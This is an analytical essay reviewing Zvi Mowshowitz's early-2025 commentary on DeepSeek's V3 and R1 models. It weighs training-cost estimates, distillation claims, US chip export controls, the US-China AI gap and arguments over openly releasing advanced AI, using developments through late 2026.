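The conclusion depends heavily on his two assumed numbers. He called the fourfold rate a guess. His own team had measured 1.68-fold a year in 2020, counting only better algorithms, and at that rate V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper. The factor of two is even less certain. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as Sonnet. If those results were right, the factor of two no longer applies and the expected saving is three to four times. With either change, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts.

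The comparison also depends on which American model one chooses. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many as V3, for similar or worse results, though Meta's model came out only five months earlier. Compared with Meta, DeepSeek was far ahead of a fourfold yearly trend, which may be why the rumours of panic came from Meta's engineers.

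Amodei had reasons to play V3 down, since he ran a competitor and was arguing for stronger export controls. He also did not give Sonnet's exact cost. But he had better information about the cost of leading American models than almost anyone else writing about DeepSeek, and others partly agreed with him. Patel and colleagues used the same fourfold rate, Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency, and Mowshowitz was "largely inclined to agree". Amodei's argument shows that V3 did not overturn the economics of AI, but it is too imprecise to establish that DeepSeek had done nothing special.

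### The step from V3 to R1

DeepSeek did not say in its first R1 paper what the extra training had cost. Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate, because disclosing the cost would reveal that the company had more chips than it admitted. In "Don't Panic", Mowshowitz assumed "a few million more". Epoch AI estimated about $1 million.

DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It reported 147,000 GPU hours, which came to $294,000, again assuming $2 per GPU hour. Of this, $202,000 went on R1-Zero, the experimental first version, $10,000 on creating training examples, and $82,000 on R1 itself. The work took about 12 days on 512 H800s. DeepSeek had first tried the method on a smaller model, using older A100 chips, and did not include that cost.

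If DeepSeek's number is right, everyone had guessed too high. The number is at least plausible, since MiniMax reported a cost of $530,000 for the same kind of training on its M1 model, also with 512 H800s, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Epoch's estimate was partly lucky. Epoch had assumed that the model wrote 65,536 answers for each training step, but the real number was 512. The cost was nowhere near 100 times lower than Epoch estimated, so DeepSeek must have used its chips much less efficiently than Epoch assumed.

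The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said that DeepSeek had made R1 for $300,000, repeating the earlier mistake of treating part of the cost as the total. The article itself explained that this came on top of about $6 million for V3.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the evidence was substantial. If DeepSeek did distill them, its GPU hours would stay the same, but OpenAI would have paid for part of the work. In that case, a company with no stronger model to learn from could not expect to match DeepSeek's costs.

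Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had probably broken OpenAI's terms of service but had almost certainly not stolen R1 in the sense people implied. The investor Vinod Khosla said R1 made the same mistakes as o1, and Mowshowitz answered that similar training would often produce similar mistakes anyway. Even OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

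During peer review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3 had trained on web pages, which would have included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not completely rule out such copying. But other laboratories had since tried DeepSeek's method, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs.

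That makes copying less necessary as an explanation but does not rule it out, and DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper. In October 2026, Taboga still described the effectiveness and cost of distillation in general as unresolved, and noted that DeepSeek's efficiency claims were mostly self-reported.

### The figures side by side

| Figure | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
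| $5.576 million (DeepSeek) | Chip time for V3's final training, at $2 an hour | Earlier experiments, staff, data, R1 |
| $294,000 (DeepSeek) | Chip time for R1-Zero, training examples and R1, at $2 an hour | V3, trials on a smaller model, staff |
| About $1 million (Epoch AI) | Early estimate of the chip time from V3 to R1 | V3, experiments, staff |
| $500 million to over $1 billion a year (Lambert) | Rough estimate of all DeepSeek's operations | Spending in other years |
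| Over $1 billion (Qureshi) | Rough estimate of chip purchases | Running costs, staff |
| $1.6 billion (Patel and colleagues) | Estimate of server purchases, including chips shared with High-Flyer | $944 million in operating costs, research staff |

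## Did DeepSeek show that US export controls had failed or that China was winning?

R1 was weak evidence that the export controls had failed, because DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips bought before the US banned them. It was better evidence that Chinese companies could stay close behind American ones, as they still do in December 2026. Mowshowitz supported the controls and thought the US was ahead, but he misjudged what President Trump would let China buy.

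### The case for keeping the controls

Most of the post's detailed case comes from other people. Samuel Hammond, the policy analyst who believed DeepSeek had used H100s, concluded that the US needed to enforce its rules better. His other points don't depend on that belief. The controls were barely one chip generation old, so he expected them to start holding China back only in 2025 and 2026. They also covered chip-making equipment and had set back SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. DeepSeek's chief executive had called the chip controls the company's biggest obstacle. Reasoning models also made computing power more important, because training them requires generating trillions of tokens.

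The forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out that American companies would keep spending more on AI. Mowshowitz inferred that DeepSeek would struggle to keep up without far more money. The Chinese state could supply the money, but DeepSeek would then need chips to spend it on. Tim Fist, who works on chip policy, noted that the US had since tightened its export controls, so DeepSeek would find the next generations of chips harder to get.

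Mowshowitz argued that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips "like everyone else", and that China was already trying as hard as it could to make its own chips and would not slow down if the US sold it more. He also believed that Nvidia could sell all the chips it made, so every chip that went to China was one that an American company could not have.

The dates support Hammond. Gregory Allen, a chip policy researcher, testified to a House committee that the first rules, of October 2022, set limits on a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Officials expected Chinese customers to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017, because they assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip for China that exceeded only one of the limits. Nvidia instead quickly produced the H800, the chip DeepSeek used.

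The US did not close this gap until October 2023, so Heim and Huang wrote in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that it was premature to call the controls ineffective. Even Dean Ball, who was sceptical of the controls, wrote that R1 did not show they were failing. He made the same case the next day in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025).

### Did the shortage of chips help DeepSeek?

Opponents of the controls could accept all this and still argue that the policy had backfired. Zhang (2025), in *DeepSeek Represents a Challenge to US Tech Oligopolies*, argued that the restrictions had spurred the innovations that would let Chinese companies challenge American ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also thought DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a side effect of the controls, since Chinese companies had to be creative with the computing they had. The controls may also help Chinese chipmaking, because a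 Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience to improve its chips.

Mowshowitz answered part of this with sarcasm, implying that most of the people who wanted to drop the controls, or said the controls had only made China stronger, hoped to trade in the chips. Two days later he discussed a clear example, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wanted to let China buy chips for running models and had disclosed a conflict of interest. But Zhang is a law professor with no chips to sell, and people with a financial interest can still be right.

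A better answer is that efficient methods make chips more valuable rather than replacing them. Suppose an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and the Chinese company finds a way to get four times as much out of each chip. The American advantage shrinks from 10 times to 2.5 times. If the Chinese company then publishes its method, as DeepSeek did, the American company can copy it and restore its tenfold advantage. With fewer chips, the Chinese company also can't run as many experiments or serve as many customers. Moonshot ran into this problem in July 2026. Taboga reports that the company had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand, and that K3 ran at less than half the speed of the two American models ranked above it.

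The point about Huawei is harder to answer. Mowshowitz claims that China was already doing all it could. That is plausible for the government but less so for companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which had little reason to buy inferior Chinese chips until the US stopped selling them better ones. But the controls on equipment make it harder for China to manufacture advanced chips.

By late 2026 Huawei had become a useful supplier but was still far behind. DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for the V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*,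 November 2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

### What Trump let China buy

Mowshowitz was not very worried that the US would drop the controls. He thought the officials in charge knew how foolish that would be, or would soon learn. He was certain that being impressed by the Chinese would not lead Trump to let them "buy our chips."

At first Trump did what Mowshowitz expected. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the weaker H20 chip. Then Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied him personally, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips. This persuaded Trump to lift the ban, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In December 2025 Trump went further and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, an improved version of the H100. Dmitri Alperovitch, of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator,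 called the decision "a disaster" on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

In January 2026 the US began considering H200 exports case by case, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees the controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

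This time Beijing held up the sales, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

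The US tightened a different part of the controls that same month. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres in other countries, and BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, issued a rule to stop this. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Selling chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also requires extra licences.

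Mowshowitz's forecast was therefore right only in a narrow sense. Trump did not give China's success as his reason for allowing the sales, and Nvidia's most advanced chips are still banned. But he approved a better chip than the H800s DeepSeek had used, and at least one of the officials Mowshowitz was counting on reportedly sped up the sales.

Beijing's response supports Mowshowitz's claim that selling chips to China would not slow its efforts to make its own. But three years of controls may have convinced Beijing never to rely on American chips again, in which case the controls helped create the determination he took for granted.

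### Was China ahead?

Mowshowitz told people who said China had won or taken the lead to calm down. He regarded DeepSeek as a fast follower. OpenAI had shown with o1 that training a model to reason worked well, and a result is much easier to reach once someone else has reached it. He cited Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who thought that reproducing o1 was not the hard part once a company had a good enough base model. Mowshowitz later granted that DeepSeek was much more innovative than other Chinese AI companies and a pioneer in efficiency.

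Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, made the opposite case. He compared DeepSeek with the first iPhone and early SpaceX, newcomers that were improving so quickly that their next product would be a shock. Mowshowitz thought the comparison probably failed because most of those newcomers had faced sluggish competitors and many had a conceptually new product, whereas DeepSeek was competing with American companies that were investing heavily and had reached the idea first.

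He did expect DeepSeek to keep improving, and predicted that V4 and R2 would appear in 2025. Neither did. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 and R1 that year, and V4 did not come out until 2026.

Mowshowitz correctly predicted that American companies would have far better models by the end of the year than those available in January. DeepSeek had reported that R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

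The gap between American and Chinese models has changed much less than the models themselves. Soon after R1's release, IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, judged that the US was three to six months ahead, though Americans had thought their lead was two years. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on a combined index of AI tests, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Taboga. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

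This counts against Hammond's expectation that the controls would open up a gap in 2025 and 2026. Perhaps the controls leaked too much to be a fair test, since Chinese companies were renting chips abroad and eventually bought some H200s. The American lead may also be larger than it looks, because companies do not release all their best models. Still, Chinese companies have kept up with much less computing power than their American rivals, and anyone who expected the chip shortage to leave them far behind by now should be less confident.

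### The missile gap

Mowshowitz saw a parallel between the "missile gap" and the mood that might push the US into a reckless race to AGI. Around 1960, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the US, and politicians used this belief to argue for a faster build-up.

Others compared R1 with Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post quoted in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*. Hammond disagreed because he thought an informed observer should have expected models about as good as DeepSeek's. He added that even after the real Sputnik, lifting US export controls on satellite technology would have made no sense.

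Mowshowitz disliked the Sputnik comparison because Sputnik had led to a space race, on which he said the US spent "4% of GDP or something". That is much too high. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at a little over 4%, which was less than 1% of GDP. Two days later he quoted a better objection from Harlan Stewart, who joked that R1 was like Sputnik if the US had already made a bigger one and the Soviets had then told everyone how to build one and given Sputniks away.

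Mowshowitz thought Americans could reasonably ask what choice they had but to race if DeepSeek had a clear path to AGI and would publish the result, if China would let it, and if nobody could stop it or make a deal. He did not say that all these conditions held, and his view that Beijing would object to open AGI suggests that at least one did not.

American politicians gave Mowshowitz reason to worry. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" and promised that the US would "dominate everything". Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban imports and exports of AI technology between the US and China. Mowshowitz wondered how buying from China and selling to it could both be harmful.

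Mowshowitz was most disappointed by Dario Amodei. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei expected AGI in 2026 or 2027 and thought China would need millions of chips to build it. If China got them, it would be one of two AI powers and might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. Otherwise, the US and its allies would lead alone for a while, and might make the lead last because AI systems could help build better ones.

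Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek's success did not mean the controls had failed. But he thought it reckless to race towards self-improving AI, and he doubted that the world would divide neatly into two sides when American companies were competing with each other. He also quoted Nathan Labenz, a podcaster, who had searched Amodei's essay and found 24 uses of the word "control", all about exports, and none of "safety" or "alignment".

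Amodei and Mowshowitz disagreed about why a lead in AI mattered. Amodei wanted democracies to have the most powerful AI. Mowshowitz thought no country would win if everyone died, so a lead mattered little unless somebody used it to make AI safe.

But Mowshowitz sometimes talked about the race in much the same way. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, from May 2025, he complained that the government was "determined to lose the AI race in the name of winning the AI race", and said that if winning was its priority it should at least try to win. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called this "a bizarre pair of claims to make". The "if" partly defends Mowshowitz, since he was holding the government to its own goal, but it is still odd for someone who thinks the race may kill everyone to complain that his side is running it badly.

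By late 2026 the US government had not abandoned AI safety as completely as Mowshowitz had feared. That year the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to a leading American model, apparently because its safeguards could be bypassed. The US and China also began talks on AI, as Mowshowitz had urged. In September the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

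### DeepSeek's plan to give AGI away

Mowshowitz summed up DeepSeek's approach to the dangers of open-source AGI as "The plan is Yolo." Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had asked publicly whether DeepSeek employed any safety researchers, and many of those who replied abused him for asking.

On 29 January Mowshowitz reported that DeepSeek had signed safety commitments drawn up by CAICT, a Chinese government-backed institute. He called this the first positive sign, however small. Signatories promised to test their models, study dangers including loss of control, and publish that research. The commitments were not legally binding, and he thought even full compliance would be nowhere near enough, but they made him more hopeful that China and the US could reach agreements on safety.

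He also wondered whether DeepSeek would stay open. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer that the company would not become closed, because it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first. Mowshowitz thought the word "first" left room for a change of mind once the ecosystem existed. He used R1 to check the translation, and its answer was that the sentence was closer to a permanent commitment.

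Supporters of open models have good arguments. Anyone can study an open model, adapt it, or run it without sending private data to the company that made it. If only a few companies or governments have the best AI, they may gain dangerous power over everyone else. Secrecy may not even work. Noahpinion argued in *Some simple lessons* that keeping this sort of model proprietary is less useful and less feasible than doing so with other technology. Ball thought American secrecy also had a downside, because DeepSeek was winning admiration by publishing work that American companies kept to themselves.

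Mowshowitz objected to openly releasing AI more capable than people, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, but he did not want to restrict R1. Defenders of openness mostly fear that the wrong people will control AI. Spreading the models widely reduces that danger but, if he is right, increases the one he fears, which is that no people will control AI. Open release also shares power less evenly than it seems to. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon argued that free models mainly benefit those with the computing power to run them.

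Mowshowitz expected the Chinese Communist Party to see the problem too. The party was happy to support a successful Chinese app, but it wanted to stay in control, and he thought open AGI was incompatible with that. DeepSeek's website censored answers on sensitive subjects, but he said R1 was "fully uncensored" for anyone who ran their own copy.

He overstated this, since downloaded copies of R1 also avoided some of these subjects. But the American company Perplexity succeeded in removing the censorship by retraining the model, and released its version in February 2025. This supports his broader point that Beijing cannot control what people do with a model after its release.

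The clash he expected has not happened. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI whom Mowshowitz quoted that week, thought R1 had taken the Chinese government by surprise, which might explain why it did not step in. But in the almost two years since, Chinese companies have continued to publish models, including some far more capable than R1, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz was talking about AGI, so the government may yet act, but so far it has tolerated much more openness than he expected.
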